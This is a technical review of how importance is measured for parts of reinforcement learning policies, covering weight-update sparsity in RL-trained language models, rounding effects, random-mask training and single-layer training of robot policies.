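# Importance measures for components of reinforcement learning policies and their reliability

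## What the parts of a policy are, and what it means for one to matter

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The rule that chooses the program's actions is called the policy. It is now usually a neural network with anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An importance measure gives each part of the network, or each decision it makes, a number for how much it matters. Engineers want these numbers so they can shrink a policy or retrain it with less computation, and researchers want them to explain a policy or find which parts of it produce an unwanted behaviour.

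The basic terms can be defined with CartPole, a standard practice task in which a policy keeps a pole hinged on a cart upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state is the situation at one moment, here the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The action is the push. The reward is 1 for every time step the pole stays up. A rollout is one episode, from the start until the pole falls or time runs out, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return from time $t$ is $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, three steps upright give a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ denotes all the weights.

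### The policy gradient, and language models as policies

Most of the policies discussed below learn by some version of the policy gradient. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, set out the idea for a network that takes in the state and puts out action probabilities: move all the weights a little in the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that direction as

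$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts of the current policy. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make the action taken more likely. The bracket before it is the amount by which the return exceeded a baseline $b$, an estimate of the return from that state. The update therefore makes actions more likely when they are followed by a better return than expected, and less likely otherwise. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. Many algorithms learn the baseline with a critic, a second network (or a second output of the same network) that estimates returns and usually isn't used to choose actions.

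The same formula applies to training language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or word fragments) written so far, the action is the next token, and a rollout is one complete response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical reward for competitive programming, which is 1 if the generated code passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

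*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) estimates the gradient for mathematics problems by sampling several responses to each prompt and weighting each one by its reward minus the group's average. If one response in four is right, the average is 0.25, so the right response gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in a response gets the same weight, including tokens that did not contribute to the success. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

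### Kinds of component

The smallest component is a single weight. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, has about 1.7 billion. A neuron combines many weighted inputs into one number. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, an attention head moves information between token positions. A module is a larger functional block, such as all the attention in one layer or the feed-forward network that follows it. A layer consists of these modules, and a transformer is a stack of dozens of layers. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) work with a robot policy made of two such stacks, each with 18 layers. One processes camera images and the instruction, and the other, called the "action expert", generates the movements.

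*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) treats the network as a black box and the decision in each state as a component. In CartPole, its method ranks decisions highest when the pole is close to falling, although the pole is more often near the centre.

Whether reinforcement learning appears to change a small part of a policy or most of it can depend on whether we count individual weights or layers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a language model's weights, but that those weights are scattered across nearly all of its weight matrices.

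### The questions inside "importance"

A component can affect a policy's actions and its return to different degrees. In a 64-layer model that Zheng and colleagues studied, the middle layers matter a good deal to how the model writes programs but very little to its success rate. They trained two versions of the model, one with a strict set of tests and one with a loose set, and then exchanged layers between them. Exchanging the middle layers changed how often the programs ran out of time or memory, but the share of problems solved stayed between 32.8% and 37.4% in all the mixed models.

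*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a Pong player with only three active neurons in one layer. Two of the neurons separate the actions fairly well, scoring 0.72 and 0.80 on a ratio that compares a neuron's activity between actions. The third scores 0.014, so its activity alone barely indicates whether the paddle will move up, move down or stay still. Removing it nevertheless cut the reward from 19.4 to 7.4. The paper's explanation is that this neuron encodes the expected return, which the critic needs. That explanation is incomplete, because the critic does not move the paddle. If the trained agent simply keeps playing without the neuron, its score can fall only because its actions changed. The neuron may work in combination with the other two, or supply a constant offset that they depend on. A statistic computed for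 each neuron separately would miss either effect.

A component's importance for acting now can also differ from its importance for later learning. When Jia and colleagues train a single layer of the robot policy, they freeze the other 35, but those layers still run. The finding that training one layer is enough concerns where the policy can improve, and gives no reason to think that the policy could act without the other layers.

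Dormant neurons, which have become nearly inactive, contribute almost nothing to the current action but might still be capacity for later learning. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that their number grows during training. On simulated robots, pruning them every 200,000 steps did no harm, so that capacity was apparently not needed there. In Atari games, agents that reused their data more heavily developed more dormant neurons and performed worse, but this correlation does not show that the dormant neurons caused the drop in performance.

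*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines necessary and sufficient components by experiment. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it (ablation) makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. To test sufficiency, experimenters usually run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, insert the component's activity from a run whose input had it, and check whether the behaviour appears.

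Passing one test does not imply passing the other, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A pathway can be sufficient without being necessary if a second pathway can do the same job. Their pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers on the insides of models found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. A component can also fail the necessity test for more than one reason. *How Do You Act?* (2020) removed groups of units from control agents, and on one task the agents generally tolerated the loss of up to half of the units. Either the missing units were idle or others carried the same information, and removing one group at a time cannot show which.

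A component can be sufficient for a gain without being the only one that is. On one simulated robot task, Jia and colleagues trained each of the 18 action-expert layers alone, starting from a policy that succeeded roughly half the time. Final success ranged from 88.00% to 95.33%. Each layer was therefore sufficient for a large gain, but none was unique or necessary, because training any of the others also produced a large gain. In the stack that processes images and language, the range was 48.67% to 92.89%, so the choice of layer mattered a great deal there. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that a small set of weights that supports learning "need not be unique".

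No single measure answers all of these questions. Gradient-based measures capture local sensitivity, the effect of a very small change. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that they can misjudge a component's overall importance in a strongly nonlinear network, even when averaged over many inputs. Conditional mutual information can be estimated from observation alone. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the information two variables share that does not depend on a third. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces notation separating one component of a policy's internal representation from all the others. With that separation, conditional mutual information can show that a neuron carries information found nowhere else, but not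 that the policy uses it.

| Family of measures | What the experimenter does | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight updates | Compares each weight before and after training | Where did training change the network? | Whether those changes affected the return |
| Training one part alone | Freezes everything else | Is this part sufficient for learning? | Whether other parts would do as well |
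| Freezing one part | Trains everything else | Is this part necessary for learning? | Whether the policy relies on it when acting |
| Swapping layers | Exchanges layers between two trained models | Does this layer carry a difference in behaviour? | What the layer does in both models alike |
| Gradient of the return | Differentiates the expected return by each weight | Would a tiny change raise or lower the return? | The effect of a large change |
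| Diagonal Fisher information | Averages squared derivatives of the log-probability of the policy's own actions | Do action probabilities react to a tiny change? | Whether the return reacts |
| Susceptibility | Changes the task slightly and tracks the component's contribution to the solution's complexity | Which aspects of the task does this part respond to? | Whether the part is necessary |
| Ablation | Removes a part and measures actions or return | Is this part necessary for acting now? | Whether it is idle or has a substitute, if nothing changes |
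| Ranking of decisions | Replaces the choice in some states by a default action | Does the choice made in this state affect the outcome? | Which part of the network makes it |
| Conditional mutual information | Records activity and actions | Does this part carry information that the others lack? | Whether the policy uses that information |

### What is different from a supervised network

An image classifier is tested on a fixed set of images, so if removing a neuron changes its accuracy, the difference is due to that neuron. A policy's actions, however, partly determine the states it is tested on. Suppose a damaged CartPole policy pushes left slightly too often. On states recorded from the intact policy, the two may agree 98% of the time, which makes the damage look trivial. But when the damaged policy runs, its small errors can carry the cart into positions the intact policy never reached,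 where the damaged policy's behavior is unknown. Pouget and colleagues observe that the altered policies in their own method visit states the original rarely meets.

Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient of the return contains no term for the shift in visited states, so rollouts of the current policy are enough to estimate how a very small change to the policy affects the return. Removing a whole neuron or layer is a larger change, and measuring its effect takes new rollouts of the altered policy.

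Jia and colleagues contrast their setting, online reinforcement learning, with learning from fixed demonstrations, where the training data stay the same. In online reinforcement learning, each change in the policy alters the experience it collects next, so two retraining runs that train different layers learn from different data. A gap between their results may reflect what each run happened to encounter as well as what each layer can do.

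The return from the same weights also varies by chance, because both the policy and the environment may be random. Lambert notes that estimates are noisiest where rewards are sparse and many samples score 0 or 1, which is the normal case in RLVR. A model that solves a problem half the time will quite often solve it three or seven times in ten attempts.

### When a score is reliable

A usable measure has to give about the same result when it is repeated, both on fresh rollouts of the same policy and on policies trained from other random seeds, because a ranking may hold for one trained network but not another. Zheng and colleagues repeated some of their runs with three seeds. Programs from the loosely tested 32-billion-parameter model hit resource limits in 17.3% (±1.3 points) of cases, against 8.7% (±0.9) for the strictly tested one. That gap is large enough to trust, but gaps between neighbouring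 layers are often much smaller, and a sample-size calculation is needed to determine how many rollouts they require.

The scores of individual parts should also predict what happens when several parts are removed together. If two neurons can stand in for each other, removing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero, yet removing both may ruin the policy. Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over all orders of adding components, are one attempt to divide such joint effects among components. Under the standard in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), every subset that includes the important components should be enough to compute the network's output. This is stricter than requiring that all the unimportant components can be removed at once, so the method also searches for the combination of partial removals that does the most damage.

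Finally, an importance measure has to be feasible to compute, which is difficult when it tests groups of components. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) notes that the computation needed to check pairs and larger groups of neurons for redundancy can grow combinatorially. In the robot study, training each of 36 layers alone, on five tasks with three seeds, comes to 540 training runs. Doing the same for every pair of layers would take 9,450. Ablation takes far less computation because it needs only new rollouts, and gradients take even less because one batch of rollouts gives an estimate for every weight at once.

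## The size of weight updates

The importance measure that takes the least computation needs only two saved copies of the policy and no rollouts. Subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it gives the weight update, one number per weight. An analyst can then count the weights that changed, rank them by how much they changed, or decompose each matrix of differences into directions and examine the largest. All three methods rely on the assumption that training changes the weights needed for the new behaviour and leaves the others roughly the same.

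For language models the count has attracted the most attention, because reinforcement learning seems to change so few weights. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training and $n$ is their number, the update sparsity is

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. A sparsity of 0.9 means that nine weights in ten ended where they started. It does not mean that those weights are idle, since an unchanged weight goes on doing whatever it did before training.

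### How few weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* compares ten publicly released models with the versions they started from, counting a weight as unchanged if it differs by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, depending on the model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86.0% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed example responses, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

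The number of weights that stay unchanged varies mainly with how far the training data are from what the model already does. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be what keeps them unchanged. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO, an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, left only about 7% unchanged when the pairs were unlike anything the model would have written. Adding or removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% against 68.8%).

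The changes are also spread very evenly across layers and weight matrices, except that the layer normalization weights, a small set that rescales activity between modules, hardly change. Counting the changed weights in each layer is therefore not a useful way to rank layers. Layers can still differ a lot when trained one at a time, as Jia and colleagues found in part of their robot policy.

Comparing only the endpoints also misses some movement. One mathematics run used PRIME, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also scores intermediate steps of a solution. Across 21 checkpoints, about 20% of the weights ended up changed, another 8% moved and came back, and 72% never visibly moved.

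### What rounding does to the count

Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps grow with the size of the number. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are 0.000122 apart, and a change of less than half that, about 0.00006, rounds back to the old value. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that, in general, the smallest change that alters a stored weight $w$ is between $|w|/512$ and $|w|/256$.

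Training steps are far smaller. With AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, which is commonly 0.000001 in these experiments. A single step of that size shows only in weights smaller than about 0.0005. A weight of 0.02 needs about sixty such steps in the same direction, and these can add up only if the software keeps a more precise copy of the weight. It usually keeps a 32-bit copy, so repeated changes in one direction eventually become visible, while changes that keep switching sign do not. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that rounding alone does not produce the sparsity. In their view, training must also favour some weights over others, and rounding then exaggerates the difference.

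Still, rounding makes the number of changed weights a questionable measure of importance. If training moves two weights, one of 0.0003 and one of 0.03, by the same amount at each step, the stored value of the smaller one changes after one step and that of the larger one after about sixty. The count therefore depends partly on how many weights were small to begin with. Zhu and colleagues find that the changed weights overlap with the smallest ones more often than chance would predict.

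The tolerance adds a second distortion. For weights below about 0.002, the next storable value is less than 0.00001 away, so a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can hide a real change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* also gives results for a tolerance of 0.00000001. With this tighter tolerance, the share of weights counted as unchanged drops from 96.0% to 71.8% in the sparsest model, which has 7 billion parameters, and from 80.8% to 52.5% in a mathematics model trained with the algorithm PPO. In another mathematics model, the share barely changes, from 68.5% to 68.1%, so the gap between it and the sparsest model shrinks from 27.5 percentage points to 3.7.

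Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one that detects exactly whether the stored value changed. On their own set of models, reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%). But when they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity in reinforcement learning disappeared. They also cite work in which 32-bit storage removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. Whether a weight counts as changed therefore depends heavily on the number format and the learning rate, neither of which is a property of the task.

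### Do repeated runs change the same weights?

If the changed weights were the ones a task needs, repeated runs should change the same ones, and to some extent they do. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. A harder test varied the seed, the data and the algorithm together. In that test, 59.1% of the weights that a DPO run changed had also changed in a PRIME run, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

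Zhu and colleagues compared five models that various developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. They measured the Jaccard overlap between models, which is the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either. For one attention matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The two-seed result above converts to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.43, compared with 0.22 by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along certain rows and columns of the matrices, and these stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place.

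An overlap like this has at least two possible explanations. Zhu and colleagues think the structure of the pretrained network steers training towards certain weights. But rounding would produce some overlap even if training pushed on every weight equally, because the same weights are small at the start of every run.

They tested their explanation on a 4-billion-parameter model by rotating the weights inside two layers, and also reordering the attention heads in one of them, without changing the model's outputs. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high everywhere else. This is good evidence that the positions of the changes depend on the starting weights, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

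The result is awkward for an importance measure under either explanation. The rotated and original networks compute the same function and learned from the same kind of data, but training changed different positions in them. How likely a position is to change therefore depends on more than what the layer does.

### Directions instead of single weights

A decomposition into directions avoids some of this dependence on individual positions. Any matrix of weight changes $\Delta W$ can be written as a sum

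$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds one pattern to the layer's output, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank of the matrix is the number of terms with nonzero strength.

An update that changes few weights can still span many directions. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix with nonzero entries only on its diagonal is 99% zeros but has the full rank of 100, while a matrix of all ones has a rank of 1. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports sparse updates whose average rank, in four models, was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

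Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reach an apparently opposite result. They kept only the first term of each update, added it to the starting model, and recovered on average 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance. They call this rank-1 dominance.

The two results do not conflict, because they measure different things. Rank counts every term, however weak, and scattered rounding errors alone could push it close to the maximum. Cai and colleagues tested which term is enough to improve the answers. They also found that most of the update lies outside the first term, which for DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, had only 19.3% of the norm (the overall size) of the full update.

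That figure also limits what can be concluded from rank-1 dominance. Before adding the first term to the model, Cai and colleagues scaled it up to the size of the whole update, which for DAPO means multiplying it by about five. When they varied the multiplier, performance peaked at about 0.7 of that level, still between three and four times the term's original size. An amplified first term is therefore sufficient for the improvement, but this does not show that the term was responsible for 99% of the improvement at the size training gave it.

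Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy as the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the trained model's, not as the share of the gain from training that the rebuilt model recovers. A relative accuracy of 99% is still impressive, but the scale starts well above zero. After only a tenth of its training, their DAPO model scored 70.25% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the finished model scored 80.95%, so the early model already had a relative accuracy of 87%.

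Several of the next directions also improved reasoning substantially when added alone, though less than the first did. This resembles the redundancy that Jia and colleagues found among layers.

Cai and colleagues also derived a score for whole modules. They tracked each module's leading direction through training and measured how well a linear fit to it predicted the model's accuracy. Feed-forward modules in the middle and upper layers tended to fit best, and attention modules worse. They then restored the leading updates of about a third of the modules at a time, and performance fell as they moved from well-fitting modules to poorly fitting ones. This score is among the best supported of the update-based scores discussed here, because the researchers tested it by intervening on the model. It takes more work than subtracting weights, since it requires a series of saved checkpoints with a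 benchmark result for each.

### Updates that avoid the principal directions

The same decomposition can be applied to the starting weights instead of the update. The terms with the largest singular values are the principal directions, the input patterns to which the pretrained layer responds most strongly. To find the principal weights, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from these terms alone and picked the largest entries. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance.

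Their explanation has three steps. First, each update can change the policy's action probabilities only a little, because the policy learns from its own rollouts and the algorithm clips large changes in probability. This limits how far the weights can move. Second, in a pretrained network, such a limited step tends to follow directions that have little effect on the outputs, which leaves the principal directions nearly intact. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes, so a bias towards updating some weights looks like sparsity.

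In support, Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning hardly changed the strongest singular values and rotated the principal directions very little, whereas supervised fine-tuning disturbed both. They found the same pattern in models trained for web search and software engineering. But a singular value cannot change by more than the size of the whole update, a bound that they also use, so any sufficiently small update preserves the principal directions whichever way it points. Supervised updates are generally much larger. In the runs of Cai and colleagues, they were at least ten times larger, with a learning rate ten times higher. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size.

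The evidence from individual weights has a similar weakness. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights fell further, which rounding would also produce.

A training experiment avoids both problems. Zhu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different masks, which are fixed lists of the weights that may change. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

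| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44 | 58.59 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.82 | 55.44 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.40 | 56.90 |
| Smallest | 58.59% | 56.69 | 57.77 |
| Non-principal or smallest | 74.02% | 56.24 | 58.37 |
| Random | 74.02% | 55.34 | 56.89 |

The principal and non-principal halves of the network contain the same number of weights, and training only the non-principal half scored about 1.5 points higher both times. Training the selected 74% of weights also beat training a random 74% both times. These gaps are consistent but small, and each seems to rest on a single training run. Training only the smallest weights did better than training the larger selected set after 320 steps but worse after 500. Even the worst choice, training only the principal weights, ended about three points behind full training.

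If the account is right, the size of a weight's update may be inversely related to its importance for acting. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which disturbing the principal weights sharply damaged a model's reasoning. The policy would then depend heavily on weights that reinforcement learning mostly leaves unchanged, and pruning the weights that moved least could remove them.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

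*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* describes a direct test of whether the changed weights matter for learning. The researchers trained all the weights and recorded which ones changed. They then went back to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data and settings, freezing the weights that had not changed.

The second model did at least as well as the first. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five tests, against 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2%, against 69.8%, a difference of 12 problems that could easily be chance. The two models' final weights were also close. Within the usual tolerance, 94.0% of them matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all of them matched within a tolerance of 0.0001.

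These agreement figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a frozen weight agrees automatically, having not changed in either run. If the mask covered 20% to 30% of the weights, as is typical of the released models, then the 6% to 9.5% that disagreed made up between a fifth and a half of the weights that were free to move. The looser tolerance is also very loose for this purpose, since at the learning rate in these runs, 0.0000005, a weight needs at least about 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001. Counting how many weights of the untrained starting model pass the same test would provide a useful comparison.

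The bigger gap is that the experiment has no control. It shows that the changed weights are sufficient for learning the task, but to conclude that they are special, we would also need to know how well another set of the same size does.

### Changing the optimizer

One reason to doubt that they are special comes from replacing AdamW. The older method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight in proportion to its gradient $g$. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

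$$\text{SGD:}\quad \Delta w = -\eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW:}\quad \Delta w \approx -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because of the division, a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as a weight with large ones, provided that its gradients keep pointing the same way.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with AdamW and with SGD. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights (roughly 700 million), and SGD changed about 0.01% (fewer than a million). Yet the two models performed about equally well over six benchmarks. AdamW averaged 55.6% and SGD 55.8% when responses were short, and AdamW averaged 69.5% and SGD 70.0% when they could be longer. On a smaller model, SGD was ahead in one setting and behind in the other.

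Mukherjee and colleagues then tested the parts of AdamW separately. SGD with the running average of gradients added still changed only 0.01% of the weights, while a method that kept AdamW's division but dropped the average changed 13.5%. The division therefore seems to account for most of the extra changes, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it lifts many tiny updates over the rounding threshold. It also spreads the update over more directions. Accounting for 99% of the update's squared size required 88% of the possible directions with AdamW and 26% with SGD.

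Another run reached the same performance as AdamW with about a thousandth as many weight changes, so nearly all of AdamW's changes were unnecessary for that performance. This is strong evidence against treating a weight as necessary because it changed. The exact ratio is less certain, because the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 used to count changes misses real changes to very small weights.

The comparison also suggests that update size means something different under each optimizer. With SGD, a weight's total movement is the sum of its gradients times the learning rate, so a large movement reflects a strong and persistent effect on the training objective. With AdamW, it mostly reflects how consistently the gradient kept its sign, regardless of the gradient's size. Update size is therefore probably easier to justify as a rough importance score with SGD, although most released models are trained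 with AdamW.

PPO also trains a critic alongside the policy. In PPO runs, AdamW changed 61.1% of the critic's weights and about 12% of the policy's, while SGD changed 8% of the critic's and about 0.08% of the policy's. Evidently, not every network in reinforcement learning has a low count of changed weights.

### Random masks

The missing control is a set of weights chosen without looking at any update. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked weights at random before training, froze all the others, and trained as usual with verifiable rewards. They drew the same proportion from every weight matrix, so each random selection covered all the layers. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically.

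Training only 1% of the weights was tested with 20 different random masks, and nearly all of them matched or exceeded full training. The average Jaccard overlap between masks was about 0.005, which is the value expected by chance. Two random 1% masks share on average 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all weights and together cover 0.0199, a ratio of about 0.005. About 99% of the weights trained with one successful mask were therefore frozen with another.

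The random masks did need a different learning rate. Adewuyi and colleagues retuned it at each sparsity level, and the fewer weights they trained, the higher it had to be. The table lists their settings for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The fourth column is the product of the previous two.

| Share trained | Weights trained | Learning rate | Rate × weights | Performance against full training |
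|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 billion | 0.000001 | 1,500 | – |
| 1% | 15 million | 0.0001 | 1,500 | Equal or better |
| 0.5% | 7.7 million | 0.0001 | 770 | About equal |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 0.001 | 1,500 | About equal |
| 0.05% | 770,000 | 0.001 | 770 | About equal |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.004 | 600 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | 0.01 | 150 | Collapse |

The product of the learning rate and the number of trainable weights matters because of how AdamW works. If each trainable weight moves by about the learning rate in the direction indicated by its gradient, the expected improvement from one small step is roughly this product times the average size of the gradients. A hundredth as many weights can therefore make the same progress if each moves a hundred times as far. Down to 0.05% of the weights, the learning rates that worked kept the product within a factor of two of its value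 in full training. The random weights were sufficient, but only when each moved much farther than it would have in full training.

The higher learning rate also prevents updates from being lost to rounding. A single update of 0.0001 is large enough to change a stored weight of 0.02, so nearly all the trainable weights can change from the first step.

This is the strongest evidence so far against update size as an importance measure. Ordinary training changes perhaps a tenth or a third of the weights. Retraining only those weights works, but so does training a random 1% of the weights, most of which ordinary training would not have changed. The success of retraining the changed weights is therefore not evidence that they were especially important. Random masks are now the obvious baseline for more deliberate ways of selecting weights, including by Fisher information.

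The updates themselves must also have been nearly orthogonal. Two masks of this kind share about 1% of their weights, so if the changes are of similar size, the cosine between the two updates is at most about 0.01. The models may well still share a leading direction of the kind Cai and colleagues describe, because a random 1% of the entries of a large rank-1 matrix preserves a faint version of its pattern.

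The choice of weights still matters somewhat. At the same budget of 1%, random weights from across the network did better than weights from only the first or only the last layer. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the selected mask beat a random one by one or two points. Their stated settings suggest that they kept the learning rate at 0.000001 throughout, so a poorly chosen set of weights could not compensate with larger updates. Retuning the learning rate for each mask might or might not shrink that gap.

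Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by the small number of directions that matter to the policy. They saved the gradients from 150 training steps of the smaller model and found that about 44 directions captured nearly all the variation. If each direction is spread thinly over the whole network, almost any large random sample of weights can reproduce a movement along it. This explains well why so many masks work, but it is less successful at predicting where they stop working. A few hundred weights should be roughly enough by this argument, yet the smaller model's performance fell sharply at 49,000 weights. Part of the reason may be the learning rate. At that point, the learning rate multiplied by the number of weights was only a tenth of its value in full training, and changing individual weights even more may have broken the model. Training did collapse more often with random masks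 than without them.

The experiment used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and runs of 100 to 150 steps, and longer or more varied training may need more weights. The researchers also scored the models only on the task they were learning. They suspect that random masks cause more forgetting of earlier skills, because these masks include principal weights that ordinary reinforcement learning would have left unchanged, but they did not test this. If they are right, the choice of which weights to change affects what the policy retains, though not how well it learns the new task.

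## Training, freezing or swapping one layer at a time

Training a random 1% of a language model's weights is sometimes enough for it to learn a task, at least when those weights are spread over every layer. Experiments on whole layers test whether a policy can learn as well in one part of the network as in another, and where it stores what it has learned. Training one layer alone tests whether learning there is sufficient, and freezing a region tests whether learning there is necessary. Both methods train some layers and freeze the rest, so every freezing result also shows whether the unfrozen layers are sufficient.

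A third intervention, transplanting, copies the trained weights of a set of layers $A$ into the starting policy and runs the resulting policy without further training. If its success rate, $T(A)$, is high, the improvement from that training run is in the weights of $A$.

### Robot policies with one trainable layer

Jia and colleagues published the most thorough single-layer study in November 2026. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The main one, π0.5, has the two 18-layer stacks described earlier. They trained it on five simulated household manipulation tasks from the LIBERO collection, choosing ones on which the model already succeeded 40% to 60% of the time. Training one layer of the action expert changes about 24 million weights, or 1% of those that full fine-tuning changes.

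Training only layer 14 of the action expert (counting from 0) did better than full fine-tuning on three of the five tasks and about as well on the other two. Layers 13, 15 and 16 were also competitive. In the stack that processes images and language, the choice of layer mattered most on tasks 29 and 79. On task 79, the example given earlier, training the worst of these layers left performance at about the policies' typical starting level.

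The evidence doesn't support ranking the action-expert layers on task 79. Each final success rate averages 450 episodes, so even if all 18 layers were equally good, chance variation between episodes would produce a gap of about 4.7 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 7.3 points, and differences between training seeds could easily account for the rest. The corresponding gap in the image-and-language stack was 44 points, which is far too large to be noise of this kind.

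Jia and colleagues also trained a single layer in each of two other models, MolmoAct2 and GR00T-N1.6, about four-fifths of the way up the action expert. Training only that layer was competitive with full fine-tuning on all five tasks in both models, and did much better on one task in GR00T-N1.6. These runs show that a late layer can be sufficient in other models, but because they tried only one layer per model, the runs don't show whether an early layer would also have worked.

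Training part of one layer is enough for π0.5. Training the attention, the feed-forward network or the normalization alone in layer 14 gave between 99.11% and 99.78% success on one task. On a second task, all three came within 3.56 percentage points of training the whole layer. Such small changes work partly because they alter the input to the frozen layers above. Jia and colleagues found that training one action-expert layer shifted attention in later, frozen layers.

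Each of these runs also trained two helper networks. At each decision, the policy proposes several movements, an "edit policy" adjusts them, and a critic picks one to carry out. The helpers might be responsible for much of the improvement, but two results suggest they aren't responsible for all of it. Without them, the policy still improved on all five tasks, and on task 79 it ended up about as good as the complete system. Training the worst image-and-language layer on that task also made little or no progress, even with the same helpers. Training the helpers with the whole policy frozen would be a more direct control.

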